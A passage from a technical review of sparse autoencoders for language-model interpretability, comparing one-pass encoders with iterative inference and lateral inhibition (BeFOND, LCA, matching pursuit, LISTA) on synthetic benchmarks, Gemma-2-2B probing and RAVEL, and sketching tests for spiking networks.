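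On average, a feature overlaps with its closest neighbour by about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would produce similar overlap in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. They recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because an SAE for a language model probably also has fewer latents than the model has features.

The main score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs each learned atom with a different true one so that the total overlap is as high as possible, then averages the overlaps, ignoring their signs. Suppose atom A overlaps with French by 0.9 and law by 0.8, while atom B overlaps with French by 0.85 and law by 0.1. The best pairing matches A with law and B with French, for an MCC of 0.825. The benchmark also gives each latent an F1 score for detecting the feature that its atom matches best.

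Of the SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested, Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Logistic regression probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the true labels, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat this gap as a failure of SAEs, but it is also good evidence that one-pass encoders can detect these features. A probe computes one weighted sum of the activity and applies a fixed function to it, just as a ReLU latent does. So there are weights that detect the features almost perfectly, and the main difficulty on this benchmark is finding them without labels.

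### What one weighted sum can't compute

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a one-pass ReLU encoder can't recover every allowed combination of features exactly if features outnumber input dimensions and at least two can be active together. This holds even when a better method could recover them all.

An example with three features in a plane shows why. The features are French, law and recipe, with new directions chosen so that every input with at most two of them has only one explanation. The French latent must equal 1 for a French text and also for a French legal text, so the law atom must add exactly zero to the French latent's weighted sum. Its contribution can't be negative, because the ReLU hides negative values only when the latent is off. The recipe atom must add zero for the same reason. But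 in a plane, a weighted sum that is zero for two different directions is zero for every direction, including French.

This is a worst-case result. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it doesn't contradict earlier proofs that an encoder can succeed on most inputs from a particular distribution. It also doesn't apply to encoders with several layers.

Their experiments suggest that the limit has practical effects, at least on small problems. They used 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time, and measured how well the latents' values correlated with the true ones. When they trained encoders directly on the true values, one with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than an SAE encoder. When the methods had to learn both the atoms and the latents, sparse coding beat the others by more than 10 per cent. Its lead was smaller when some features were much more common than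 others, as they are in language. The encoder with a hidden layer has no lateral inhibition, so part of the improvement comes from using a more flexible encoder.

Vafaii and colleagues extend the limit to probabilities. In their model of the data, each feature is independently present or absent, and the activity includes Gaussian noise. For two features, they work out which change in the input raises the log-odds of feature 1 fastest. Its direction is

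φ₁ + [P(2 | 1) − P(2 | not 1)] φ₂

Here P(2 | 1) is the probability that feature 2 is present, given the input and the presence of feature 1. If the input makes it obvious whether feature 2 is present, the bracket is close to zero and the direction is close to φ₁. If feature 2 is in doubt and the atoms overlap positively, the bracket is negative and the direction tilts away from φ₂. The best direction depends on the input, but a single weighted sum has a fixed direction, so no function of that sum can give the exact probability unless the atoms are orthogonal or parallel.

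The proof covers ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, and BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs that use a fixed threshold after training. It doesn't cover TopK, because whether a TopK latent is active depends on the values of all the others. But TopK's competition ignores overlap, so its results can also be wrong.

### Rain or sprinkler

Vafaii and colleagues illustrate the limit with a wet lawn. Rain adds 2 to the lawn's wetness and 3 to the roof's, while a sprinkler adds 2 to the lawn's only. Rain and the sprinkler each have a prior probability of 10 per cent, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1.05. In both cases below, the lawn's measured wetness is 2. The roof's is 3 in one case and 1.5 in the other, which is halfway between the values expected with and without rain.

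| Method | Rain, unclear roof | Sprinkler, unclear roof | Rain, wet roof | Sprinkler, wet roof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 29.2% | 29.2% | 96.1% | 3.3% |
| BeFOND | 22.9% | 22.9% | 97.4% | 2.0% |
| Best one-pass encoder | 21.8% | 13.9% | 95.8% | 6.4% |

The sprinkler doesn't wet the roof, but a wet roof makes it far less likely that the sprinkler was on, because rain then explains the wet lawn. The one-pass encoder approximates this by subtracting about a third of the roof's wetness from the sprinkler's score. This fixed correction is too strong when it's unclear whether the roof is wet and too weak when the roof is wet. Vafaii and colleagues fitted the encoder numerically to be the best of its kind, so poor training doesn't explain these errors.

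BeFOND's answers aren't exact either, because it gives each cause a separate probability and so can't represent rain and the sprinkler as alternatives. Its average error over all inputs, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact probabilities, was 0.0085, compared with 0.0216 for the encoder. Both errors are small, but the example has only two features. It's harder to say how much such errors matter when thousands of features overlap.

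### How BeFOND works

BeFOND has no trained encoder. Each latent i has a probability rᵢ of being present and a value uᵢ, which is the logarithm of the odds. With noise of variance 1, the values follow

u̇ᵢ = φᵢ·x − ½‖φᵢ‖² − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (φᵢ·φⱼ) rⱼ − β(uᵢ − u₀ᵢ)

The first term is the match between the atom and the input. The second is a fixed penalty that is larger for longer atoms. The sum is lateral inhibition weighted by the overlap between atoms, as in the locally competitive algorithm. The last term is a leak towards a reference value u₀ᵢ. Inference starts from the prior probabilities, and BeFOND repeatedly replaces the reference with the current uᵢ, so later steps can move further from the prior.

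In the lawn example, the two atoms have an overlap of 4, or about 3.6 after dividing by the noise variance. The probability of rain is 0.745 higher when the roof is wet than when it is unclear. This lowers the sprinkler's log-odds by about 2.7 (3.6 × 0.745), which divides its odds by about 15. The encoder's correction depends only on the roof measurement, whereas BeFOND's depends on how likely rain is given all the evidence.

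BeFOND has lateral inhibition but sends no spikes. Its units exchange graded probabilities, so its results are evidence only about inhibition.

Vafaii and colleagues prove that, with enough steps, BeFOND's inference beats every one-pass encoder of the type above if it uses the true atoms and prior probabilities and the features aren't too strong. If all the atoms have the same length, a length below twice the noise's standard deviation meets the condition on strength. With stronger features, the circuit can have several stable answers, one for each competing explanation, and the guarantee no longer applies.

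### Results as overlap increases

To test BeFOND on SynthSAEBench, Vafaii and colleagues kept the 16,384 features and gave each model 4,096 latents, but varied the number of dimensions. The features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. The table gives the average MCC over three seeds.

| Method | Inference | 1,536 dimensions | 384 dimensions | 256 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | Iterative | 0.815 | 0.799 | Highest |
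| JumpReLU | One pass | 0.739 | 0.712 | 0.559 |
| Matching pursuit | Iterative | 0.706 | 0.696 | 0.682 |
| Matryoshka | One pass | 0.671 | 0.623 | 0.509 |
| Mean-field | Iterative | 0.662 | 0.721 | 0.470 |
| BatchTopK | One pass | 0.641 | 0.624 | 0.488 |
| ReLU with L1 | One pass | 0.599 | 0.591 | 0.578 |

BeFOND scored highest at every size. Its lead was already large at 1,536 dimensions, where inhibition should matter least, so something other than inhibition must contribute. Among the one-pass models, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK deteriorated sharply at 256 dimensions, as you might expect from the theory. But the plain ReLU SAE hardly changed, although its latents don't compete. It had the lowest score of any method at 1,536 dimensions and the highest of any one-pass method at 256.

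The benchmark also suits BeFOND, because BeFOND treats each feature as present or absent and the strengths of the benchmark's features don't vary much. Vafaii and colleagues made them vary even less by switching off an option that scales a specific feature's strength with that of the general feature above it. Features in a language model may vary much more in strength. Chanin is also a co-author of the BeFOND paper, which should have helped the team set up the benchmark and the baselines properly, but replication by another group would still be useful.

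### How much comes from the inhibition

Vafaii and colleagues tested the inhibition by changing the lateral term in BeFOND and training it again. At 256 dimensions, they got these results:

| Lateral interactions | MCC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.281 |
| Suppressive only | 0.686 |
| Excitatory only | 0.283 |

Atoms in random directions would score about 0.25 here by a rough calculation, so the models without suppression learned almost nothing. The model with only excitatory interactions also activated nearly all of its 4,096 latents. Each result comes from a single seed, but the effect is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it.

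However, this experiment tests inhibition against no correction for overlap, not against a trained encoder. Without the lateral term, a BeFOND latent responds to the match between its own atom and the input, whereas an SAE's learned encoder weights can partly correct for overlap, as in the lawn example. BeFOND's score of 0.686 with inhibition is therefore more fairly compared with the ReLU SAE's 0.578 than with BeFOND's 0.281 without inhibition. That leaves a lead of about 0.11, some of which may come from the different rules the two models use to learn their atoms.

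### How much comes from the learning rule

The mean-field model in the earlier table also infers its latents iteratively, but iterative inference alone was evidently not enough to beat the one-pass SAEs consistently. The model did better than all of them at 384 dimensions, but at 256 its MCC fell to 0.470, below every one-pass SAE, and about 1,650 of its 4,096 latents were dead.

The mean-field model learns its atoms with Adam, the standard optimizer for SAEs, while BeFOND uses a rule that compensates for rare features. With ordinary gradient descent, an atom improves only when its feature is active, so the atom for a feature that occurs a hundredth as often improves about a hundredth as fast. The most common feature in SynthSAEBench can occur 800 times as often as the rarest. Adam reduces the resulting differences in learning speed but doesn't remove them.

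BeFOND changes its atoms according to

Φ̇ = η(xrᵀ − ΦE)E_p⁻¹

averaged over a batch of inputs. The part in parentheses is the ordinary learning signal, which strengthens atoms that are active together with the input and subtracts what the model already explains. E records how often latents are active, alone and in pairs, according to the inferred probabilities, and E_p records the same quantities according to the reference probabilities. Multiplying by the inverse of E_p divides out the frequency. If the two matrices match and the inferred latents stay fixed, Vafaii and colleagues prove that the errors in all the atoms shrink at the same rate, however rare the features are.

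The researchers tested this with one latent for each of the 16,384 features. The full model reached an MCC of 0.5 after 1,000 updates. Two variants that learned their atoms with the ordinary gradient were still below 0.5 after 100,000 updates. One of them kept BeFOND's inference method, so the learning rule made a very large difference even with the inhibition in place. The researchers tuned each version separately, so some of the difference may come from other settings.

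The ablations suggest that BeFOND needs inhibition when overlap is high and needs its learning rule to find rare features. They don't show how well a one-pass encoder would do with the same learning rule, and no baseline combines the two. An SAE trained with that rule might close much of the gap at low overlap, where BeFOND leads even though inhibition has less to correct.

### Better inference on an SAE's own dictionary

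Barin-Pacela and colleagues isolated the effect of inference after training by swapping the encoder while keeping the atoms fixed. They trained several types of SAE on synthetic data with ten active features, then computed the latents in three ways: with the SAE's encoder, with FISTA starting from zero, and with FISTA starting from the encoder's output. Their MCC compares the latents' values with the true values, so it isn't directly comparable with the scores above.

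All three methods scored between about 0.15 and 0.4. The exception was TopK, which learned accurate atoms when there were few features. With 100 features, its atoms overlapped the true ones by 0.93 on average, and its latents scored about 0.87. The sparsity penalty also mattered a little. With 5,000 features, the best penalty raised FISTA's score to about 0.4 on some SAE dictionaries, compared with 0.25 for the encoder, but the true dictionary still gave far better results.

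The dictionary was clearly the main problem once training had finished, but inference also affects which dictionary a model learns. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues also used FISTA during dictionary learning, the score on problems of moderate size rose to between 0.75 and 0.95. With 100 features, 1,000 training examples were enough to reach 0.98. TopK and ReLU SAEs stayed at around 0.35 to 0.45 in that experiment, even with 100,000 examples. Larisch and colleagues found something similar in their spiking network. Removing inhibition during learning made the features less varied, but blocking it afterwards left them unchanged.

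The larger-scale experiments are weaker evidence about SAEs in practice. With 5,000 features, neither the SAEs nor FISTA-based learning found the right atoms. But the models had only 5,000 training examples, so a typical feature appeared in about ten of them. In SynthSAEBench, even the rarest feature appears about 100,000 times in the usual 200 million examples.

Iterative inference has a clearer advantage with new combinations of features. In another test, feature 1 occurred with only one half of the other features during training and only the other half during testing. A classifier then predicted whether feature 1 was strong. With up to 500 features, its accuracy was about 92 per cent using latents from FISTA-based dictionary learning, compared with 83 per cent for a probe on the raw activity. SAE latents had no consistent advantage over the raw activity.

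A more flexible encoder didn't solve this problem. In a small example with three features, adding a layer to the encoder gave almost perfect latents for the combinations in its training data. For the new combination, it used latents from the old ones and was completely wrong. The improvement that O'Neill and colleagues found with a hidden layer may therefore depend on testing with familiar combinations. FISTA doesn't need the combinations to be familiar, though it does need good atoms.

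On real activity from Gemma-2-2B, the differences are much smaller. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on eight text datasets, and the average accuracy was 95.8 per cent with FISTA-based dictionary learning, 95.6 per cent with the raw activity and 94.6 per cent with a TopK SAE. These tests didn't hold out any combinations of concepts.

### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit is a simpler way to let latents influence one another. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, turned it into an SAE encoder. At each step, it finds the atom that best matches what is left of the input, records the strength of the match, and subtracts that much of the atom:

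r ← r − (φᵢ·r)φᵢ

Here r is the remainder, which starts as the whole input. The subtraction lowers the match between r and any other atom φⱼ by (φᵢ·φⱼ) times the recorded strength. This is the same overlap-weighted inhibition as in LCA, except that one unit at a time inhibits the others. The remainder now has no component along φᵢ, so the next step works on the part of the input that φᵢ doesn't capture.

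Costa and colleagues argue that this encoder suits hierarchies of concepts. They expect a general concept and a more specific one beneath it to have orthogonal atoms, while concepts at the same level may overlap. The encoder can find the general concept first and the specific one in the remainder. On synthetic trees with this structure, their SAE preserved the relations both within and between levels, while the other SAEs they tried, including a Matryoshka SAE, did not. Another encoding step never makes the reconstruction worse, so users can choose the number of active latents after training.

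Matching pursuit's weakness is that it doesn't correct earlier selections. With the original three atoms, French at (1, 0), law at (0, 1) and recipe at (0.6, 0.8), an input with recipe at strength 1 and law at 0.5 is (0.6, 1.3). Matching pursuit selects recipe first, at a strength of 1.4, because law's contribution also matches the recipe atom. It then finds only 0.18 of law in the remainder. LCA with a very small penalty gets both strengths right, because the recipe latent can fall as the law latent rises. Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe the same fault and add that the encoder can't drop an atom it selected by mistake.

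On SynthSAEBench, matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction of the types that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested, but poor MCC and F1 scores. As the number of dimensions fell, their reconstruction improved while both scores got worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that these SAEs exploit accidental overlaps between atoms. When many atoms share few dimensions, some atom will match almost any remainder, so choosing it reduces the error even if its feature is absent. They suggest that this is why simple encoders are so hard to outperform. Matching pursuit SAEs also combine good reconstruction with weaker concept detection on Gemma-2-2B.

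Later results from Vafaii and colleagues are more favourable to matching pursuit. Its MCC fell only from 0.706 to 0.682 as the number of dimensions dropped from 1,536 to 256, and at 256 it was about 0.1 above the best one-pass SAE. Matching pursuit may well exploit accidental overlaps, but high overlap degraded its atoms less than those of most other SAEs. This resistance to overlap might be a good reason to prefer matching pursuit, though its better reconstruction is not.

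### An encoder with one correction

A compromise is to keep the trained encoder and add a small amount of inhibition. Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun's 2010 method, LISTA (learned ISTA), replaces many ISTA updates with a few steps that have learned weights. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that 10 to 20 of these steps can match the quality of more than 100 FISTA steps.

One of SynthSAEBench's designers asked Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, to improve the SAEs on the benchmark and left it to run experiments overnight. Claude found the LISTA paper on its own and adapted the method. Its encoder computes the latents once, reconstructs the input, passes the remaining error through the same encoder weights and uses 0.3 times the result to adjust the latents. Each active latent can therefore suppress others that respond to its atom, so this is a weak, learned form of lateral inhibition.

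The finished SAE had an F1 score of 0.97, up from 0.88 and about the same as the labelled probes, and an MCC of 0.84, up from 0.78. The highest achievable MCC with 4,096 latents is probably about 0.87, which a decoder of that size reached when trained on the true feature strengths. LISTA accounts for only a few percentage points of the improvement. Claude also lowered k gradually during training, changed how the Matryoshka levels learn and gave more weight to badly reconstructed examples.

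LISTA worked best with one correction. With more than three, the SAE reconstructed its input better but matched the true features less well, much like the matching pursuit SAEs. This counts against the idea that an encoder should get as close as possible to full iterative inference. But BeFOND recovered features well with many more steps, so repetition itself may not be the problem. LISTA trains the encoder and the atoms together through all its steps, so training can reduce the reconstruction error through joint solutions that don't use the true features. BeFOND derives its inhibition directly from the atoms and doesn't train through the inference steps.

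Another researcher's Claude agents reached an F1 of 0.989 on the same benchmark by checking each active latent after encoding. They subtracted the other latents' contributions from the input, measured how well the latent's atom matched the remainder, and switched the latent off if the match was weak. That match is the quantity uᵢ that LCA compares with its threshold, so the check amounts to one round of explaining away. The score is higher than the probes' 0.974, which fits the theory that a single weighted sum can't make full use of the evidence. But the agents tried many ideas against one benchmark, so part of the gain may be specific to it.

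In tests of the LISTA encoder on language models, the correction of 0.3 that had worked on synthetic data seemed to break the SAEs. The effect of smaller corrections was hard to distinguish from the noise in the evaluations.

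## Whether the features are easier to interpret

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't calculate an MCC for its latents. Instead, they judge latents by how easily people can describe them and by how well the latents detect or control concepts that people can name. BeFOND, which infers its latents through lateral inhibition, is clearly better than ordinary SAEs at controlling concepts and slightly better at detecting them. Other methods with iterative inference have often done worse than ordinary SAEs. No one seems to have run these tests on a spiking network with lateral inhibition.

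### People and language models as judges

The most direct test is to show people the inputs that activate a latent and ask whether those inputs share a concept. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first released in 2024) studied SAEs for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and examined 50 random latents and 50 of the model's own neurons. It found the neurons much harder to interpret because a typical neuron responded in several unrelated contexts.

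At a minute each, inspecting the 524,288 latents of the largest Gemma dictionary would take one person more than four years of full-time work. A judge who sees only the inputs that activate a latent also can't tell which other inputs should have activated it. Such missed activations are common, since *A is for Absorption* (2024) found feature absorption in every language model SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones.

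Automatic scoring uses a language model as the judge. In the usual procedure, described in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), a language model reads examples of a latent's activity and writes an explanation, such as "references to legal contracts". The explanation is then used to predict the latent's activity, and the score measures how closely the predictions match the real values. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Claude 3 Opus did this for 100 latents and 100 neurons, and the latents again scored much higher. Some researchers use a simpler version in which the judge only classifies examples. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), the score is the share of correct classifications, so guessing gives 0.5.

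The main problem with these scores, as the title of the 2025 paper states, is that latents can be about as easy to explain in a network with random weights as in a trained one. A good score therefore doesn't show that the network has learned the concept. This can happen because a latent that responds to a single word is easy to explain, and random weights can preserve plenty of information about which word is present.

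The score also depends on the choice of texts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a latent that responds strongly to "living room" in English but not in French. If all the test texts were in English, the explanation "living room" could score very well and still be wrong.

### An early comparison by eye

An early comparison between inhibition and an autoencoder also relied on inspection. Kim, Onweller and colleagues (2020), in *The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding*, trained two models on 1,000 information graphics, such as line graphs and bar charts. They chose these images because a chart's designer includes every element for a reason. One model inferred its latents with LCA, and the other was a convolutional autoencoder. Each had 128 filters of 16 × 16 pixels.

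The autoencoder learned nothing recognizable until Kim and colleagues added noise to its inputs. It then learned edges and line segments, but too much noise made its training unstable. The researchers then picked out filters for a red diagonal line and a blue one in each model. The autoencoder's two filters responded almost identically to a test chart, while the LCA latents were active only where the chart closely matched their atoms.

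LCA used 5 of its 128 latents to rebuild one patch of that chart, while the autoencoder used all 128. Across the whole dataset, the average cross-correlation between activation maps was 29.54 for LCA and 420.80 for the autoencoder.

Kim and colleagues conclude that competition makes a dictionary more interpretable, but their experiment compares a sparse code with a dense one, because the autoencoder's activity wasn't sparse. An SAE might have shown much of the same improvement without lateral inhibition. They also decided for themselves which atoms had a clear meaning, without independent raters. The study is mainly of historical interest, because it argued, before SAEs became popular, that inhibition makes features easier to interpret.

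### Detecting a concept and changing it

Single-feature probing uses labelled data instead of the judge. For each concept, researchers find the latent whose average activity differs most between texts with and without the concept. They train a simple classifier on that latent alone and measure its accuracy on new texts. A five-feature version combines the five best latents, which helps when a concept is spread across several of them.

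A latent can pass this test without having the meaning its score suggests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, one of the best latents for deciding whether a historical figure is male responds to references to women. The classifier can use it just as well by giving it a negative weight. Some other high-scoring latents had no apparent connection to their tasks.

The language model may also make no use of a concept that its latents detect. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes the same problem in image-recognition networks. Many of their units responded selectively to recognizable objects, but selectivity poorly predicted how much a unit mattered for the task. In other experiments, altering some of the interpretable units showed that they did have a function. Researchers therefore have to test detection and causal effect separately.

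RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark, tests the causal effect of latents. For example, a researcher might take a prompt about Paris and replace the values of some latents with those from a prompt about Tokyo, trying to change only the country. The "cause" score measures how often the target attribute changes, as when the model places Paris in Japan. The "isolation" score measures how often other attributes stay the same, as when the model still gives French as the local language.

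The overall disentanglement score is the average of the cause and isolation scores. An intervention with no effect would score about 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, and one that changed everything would score the reverse. Both would average about 0.5, so 0.5 is a more sensible baseline than 0.

A high RAVEL score doesn't require every latent to be clear, because an intervention can change many latents at once. Neither RAVEL nor probing penalizes a dense code. Vafaii and colleagues tested several Gemma Scope SAEs with 524,288 latents. As the average number of active latents rose from 22 to 227, single-feature accuracy rose from 0.713 to 0.774 and the RAVEL score from 0.614 to 0.756. The denser SAEs did better on both measures, but a person would surely find a list of 22 latents easier to read than one of 227.

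### BeFOND on Gemma

Vafaii and colleagues trained BeFOND and several other methods on activity from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, using 50 million tokens for each. They first whitened the activity, which makes its dimensions uncorrelated and equally variable. The table gives the results for 524,288 latents, averaged over three training runs for BeFOND and five for the other new models. The last row shows a Gemma Scope SAE that Google had trained on 8 billion tokens.

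| Method | One-feature accuracy | Five-feature accuracy | RAVEL | Cause | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.789 | 0.817 | 0.827 | 0.800 | 0.854 |
| BatchTopK | 0.773 | 0.814 | 0.748 | 0.719 | 0.776 |
| Matryoshka | 0.774 | 0.813 | 0.743 | 0.708 | 0.778 |
| Mean-field | 0.751 | 0.786 | 0.685 | 0.622 | 0.748 |
| Gemma Scope (JumpReLU) | 0.774 | 0.811 | 0.756 | 0.733 | 0.778 |

The RAVEL result is the strongest evidence so far that a method with lateral inhibition can produce more useful latents in a language model. BeFOND changed the target attribute more often than BatchTopK and disturbed the other attributes less. It led at every dictionary size, and with only 16,384 latents it scored 0.786, higher than any one-pass SAE in the comparison.

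The advantage in detection is much smaller. With one latent, BeFOND correctly classified about 15 more texts per 1,000 than Matryoshka. With five, it correctly classified only 3 more per 1,000 than BatchTopK, and slightly fewer than a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,536 latents. Five BatchTopK latents therefore carry almost as much information about these concepts as five BeFOND latents, but BeFOND's best latent holds slightly more of it. This is modest evidence that BeFOND is easier to interpret, because a person would rather examine one latent than five.

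Even BeFOND's single-feature lead depends on dictionary size. The best Gemma Scope SAEs were slightly more accurate than BeFOND at 16,384 and 65,536 latents, but BeFOND was more accurate at 131,072. Its accuracy rose from 0.771 to 0.789 between the smallest and largest dictionaries, while BatchTopK and Matryoshka each gained about 0.006.

Vafaii and colleagues stress how little data BeFOND needs. At the largest size, it reached Gemma Scope's single-feature accuracy after about 6 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the data Google used. But BatchTopK also came very close to Gemma Scope on both tests after 50 million tokens, so evidently much of Google's extra data did little to improve these scores. The whitening also used 500 million tokens, although it needed only their averages and correlations.

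Training BeFOND takes 12 to 14 times as long as training BatchTopK. With 524,288 latents on eight powerful GPUs, BeFOND took about 16 minutes to train on a million tokens, and BatchTopK took 70 seconds. At that speed, 50 million tokens would take about 14 hours instead of one. Training a one-pass SAE for that long probably wouldn't close the gap on RAVEL, because the Gemma Scope SAE was trained on 160 times as much data and still scored only 0.756.

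Neither test involves a person interpreting the latents. The results show that BeFOND's latents are better for detecting and changing the concepts in these benchmarks, but they might be no easier to understand. BatchTopK's best scores at the largest size came from SAEs with a target of 800 active latents per token, which is about a third of the number of dimensions in the layer and too many for a short description. A fair test of readability would compare explanation scores or blinded human ratings for BeFOND and SAEs with equal numbers of active latents.

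### Where iterative inference has disappointed

Vafaii and colleagues also cite a less encouraging test by one of their co-authors, David Chanin. In December 2025 he trained matching pursuit SAEs on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, using about 32,000 latents and 300 million tokens. He compared them with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with the same average number of active latents, either 85 or 265.

The matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activity best in every comparison, but they were clearly worse at probing, whether the classifier used one latent or 16. They also had much more feature absorption than the other SAEs. This was surprising because Costa and colleagues had designed the encoder with hierarchies of concepts in mind, which is where absorption occurs.

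This result is less surprising given the Asia and India example, which suggested that better inference could make absorption more complete. Chanin didn't present the test as rigorous, but he advised against making matching pursuit SAEs a first choice for interpreting language models. They also took about a day to train, while a comparable ordinary SAE took about two hours.

Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, are much more optimistic about iterative inference. They blame one-pass encoders for several common SAE faults, including absorption, dead latents and feature splitting, in which several latents share one concept. They argue that an encoder learns a single set of weights for all inputs, while interpretability requires the best description of each one. They report that many of these faults eased significantly when they reduced the encoder's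 role or removed the encoder.

Vafaii and colleagues report detailed results that are more mixed. Refining a BatchTopK SAE's latents with ISTA improved reconstruction but hardly changed the probing scores. Removing the encoder entirely made feature splitting worse in a TopK SAE for Gemma and produced more dead latents in a standard SAE for Pythia-160M. However, the same kinds of inference on Pythia-160M made probes aimed at particular concepts more selective, and interventions on the model's output generally worked better.

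Sun, Wang and Hu also propose LocA-SAE, an alternative that takes less compute. It divides the latents into groups and handles each group separately, without iterative inference. On Gemma it had no dead latents, but it scored below a standard SAE on the probing tests.

### What separates the gains from the failures

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test.

| Method | Dictionary | Detecting concepts | Interventions |
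|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | Learned with its own inference | Slightly better than one-pass SAEs in large dictionaries | Clearly better |
| ISTA refinement | Taken from a trained SAE | Little change | Generally better on Pythia-160M |
| Matching pursuit | Learned with its own inference | Worse | Too slow to test |
| Mean-field | Learned with its own inference | Worse | Worse |

Iterative inference has done better on interventions than on detection wherever researchers tested both, except in the mean-field model. The three-atom example suggests why. With a single thresholded projection and λ at 0.2, the recipe latent is 0.8 for a recipe, 0.6 for a legal text and 0.4 for a French text. A probe with a threshold of 0.7 would separate the recipe from the other two, even though the latent is active on all three.

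With the projection, deleting the recipe latent would only partly remove the recipe, because the recipe also activates the French latent at 0.4 and the law latent at 0.6. Those two together still point mostly along the recipe atom. The deletion lowers the reconstruction's strength in that direction from 1.52 to 0.72, so about half of the recipe remains. Deleting the French and law latents too would remove the rest, but in a French recipe it would also remove the French. With inhibition, only the recipe latent is active, so deleting it is enough.

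A trained encoder would do better than this simple projection, but BeFOND's behaviour on Gemma fits the explanation. Vafaii and colleagues varied the number of inference steps from 1 to 40 without changing the trained atoms. Probing accuracy peaked within the first few steps, whereas the RAVEL score generally kept improving with more steps. Detection therefore seems to need only a little explaining away, less than clean interventions do.

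Iterative inference alone is not enough, though. The mean-field model used 20 steps and still scored below BatchTopK and Matryoshka on RAVEL at every dictionary size. It lacked BeFOND's learning rule for rare features, and its single-feature accuracy fell from 0.761 to 0.751 as the dictionary grew, while BeFOND's rose. Larger dictionaries have more room for rare features, so the learning rule could well explain the difference. But the mean-field model was also hard to train. Vafaii and colleagues had to clip its updates and skip some batches to keep it stable, so it may simply be a weak baseline.

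Interpretability also depends on what the training rewards. Matching pursuit SAEs may have improved their reconstruction on Gemma by exploiting accidental overlaps, as they seemed to do on SynthSAEBench. BeFOND doesn't train through its inference steps, which may keep it from exploiting some of these overlaps, but its absorption on Gemma would need to be measured to test this.

The results of Sun, Wang and Hu are easier to explain, because ISTA can't fix a poor dictionary taken from an SAE. Vafaii and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the encoder swap by Barin-Pacela and colleagues.

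The extra flexibility of an iterative encoder might also matter more than inhibition itself. O'Neill and colleagues report that more expressive encoders gave more interpretable features on language models, and their encoder with a hidden layer has no lateral inhibition. On Gemma, nobody has yet compared BeFOND with a version that lacks inhibition, or with a deeper one-pass encoder that uses BeFOND's learning rule. Without those comparisons, I would conclude only that inhibition can help with interventions when the model also learns good atoms.

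### The missing test of spiking networks

In all the methods above, units exchange graded values rather than spikes. Research on interpreting spiking networks has mostly asked how a trained classifier recognizes its classes. De Laet and colleagues (2025), for example, identify the filters that matter for each class, then produce average pictures of what those filters respond to and heatmaps that explain individual decisions.

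*Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) comes closer to scoring individual units. It studies a spiking network trained with labels to sort CIFAR-100 images into 100 classes. Each neuron can fire up to four times per image, and the paper calculates how much information its spike count gives about the class. This is a useful measure of detection but a misleading guide to interpretability. If all classes were equally common, a neuron that fired for only one class would provide just 0.08 bits, while a neuron that fired for an arbitrary half of the classes would provide 1 bit. The paper also calculates the information for each class separately, which would show that the first neuron responds to only one class.

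In one spiking network, neurons encoded the class reliably only in rare moments when many related neurons in the previous layer fired together. If this is common in spiking networks, tests of single neurons could miss information that groups of neurons carry. The network's layers have no lateral inhibition, so this result can't show whether inhibition makes the units easier to interpret.

Networks that learn from images would be the easiest place to start. *DISCOVER* (2023) labelled winner-take-all units that don't spike. It measured how well each concept in a list matched each image in a set, recorded every unit's responses to the same images, and labelled the unit with the concept whose pattern of matches was most similar. The same procedure could use spike counts. It wouldn't suit SAILnet very well, because few people have a name for a short edge at a particular angle. The spiking network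 would therefore need to learn larger parts or objects.

A direct comparison with SAEs would require training a spiking network on a language model's activity. Pythia-160M would be a sensible first choice because it is small and several groups have already trained SAEs on it. The neurons could receive the activity as graded input, as they do in *Local dendritic balance enables learning of efficient representations* (2020). There, a neuron's voltage is the weighted sum of its inputs plus lateral inhibition from other neurons' spikes, and the chance of a spike rises exponentially as the voltage nears the threshold. That model was built to represent complex inputs with a small population, so its use with a large dictionary would need testing. Training should also not force all neurons to fire equally often, because concepts in text vary greatly in frequency.

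To separate the effects of spikes and inhibition, they would need at least these versions:

| Version | Spikes | Inhibition during learning | Inhibition during testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full spiking network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Graded copy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inhibition blocked after learning | Yes | Yes | No |
| No inhibition | Yes | No | No |
| JumpReLU SAE | No | No | No |

All versions should have the same number of units and about the same number active per token, since denser codes tend to score better. Probing could use the spike counts directly. For RAVEL, the researchers would have to fit a decoder that turns the counts back into activity, then add back its reconstruction error so that this error didn't affect the measured effect of the intervention. People who didn't know which version they were judging could rate a random sample of units, using examples where each unit was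 active and examples where it was silent.

Comparing the first two versions would show how much using spikes lowers the score. If the graded copy scored well and the spiking network scored badly, the researchers could repeat the test with longer counting windows. If the spiking network's score then recovered, that would suggest noisy spike counts had lowered it, whereas a score that stayed low would suggest the network's atoms were worse.

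## Whether inhibition inside a network makes its own neurons interpretable

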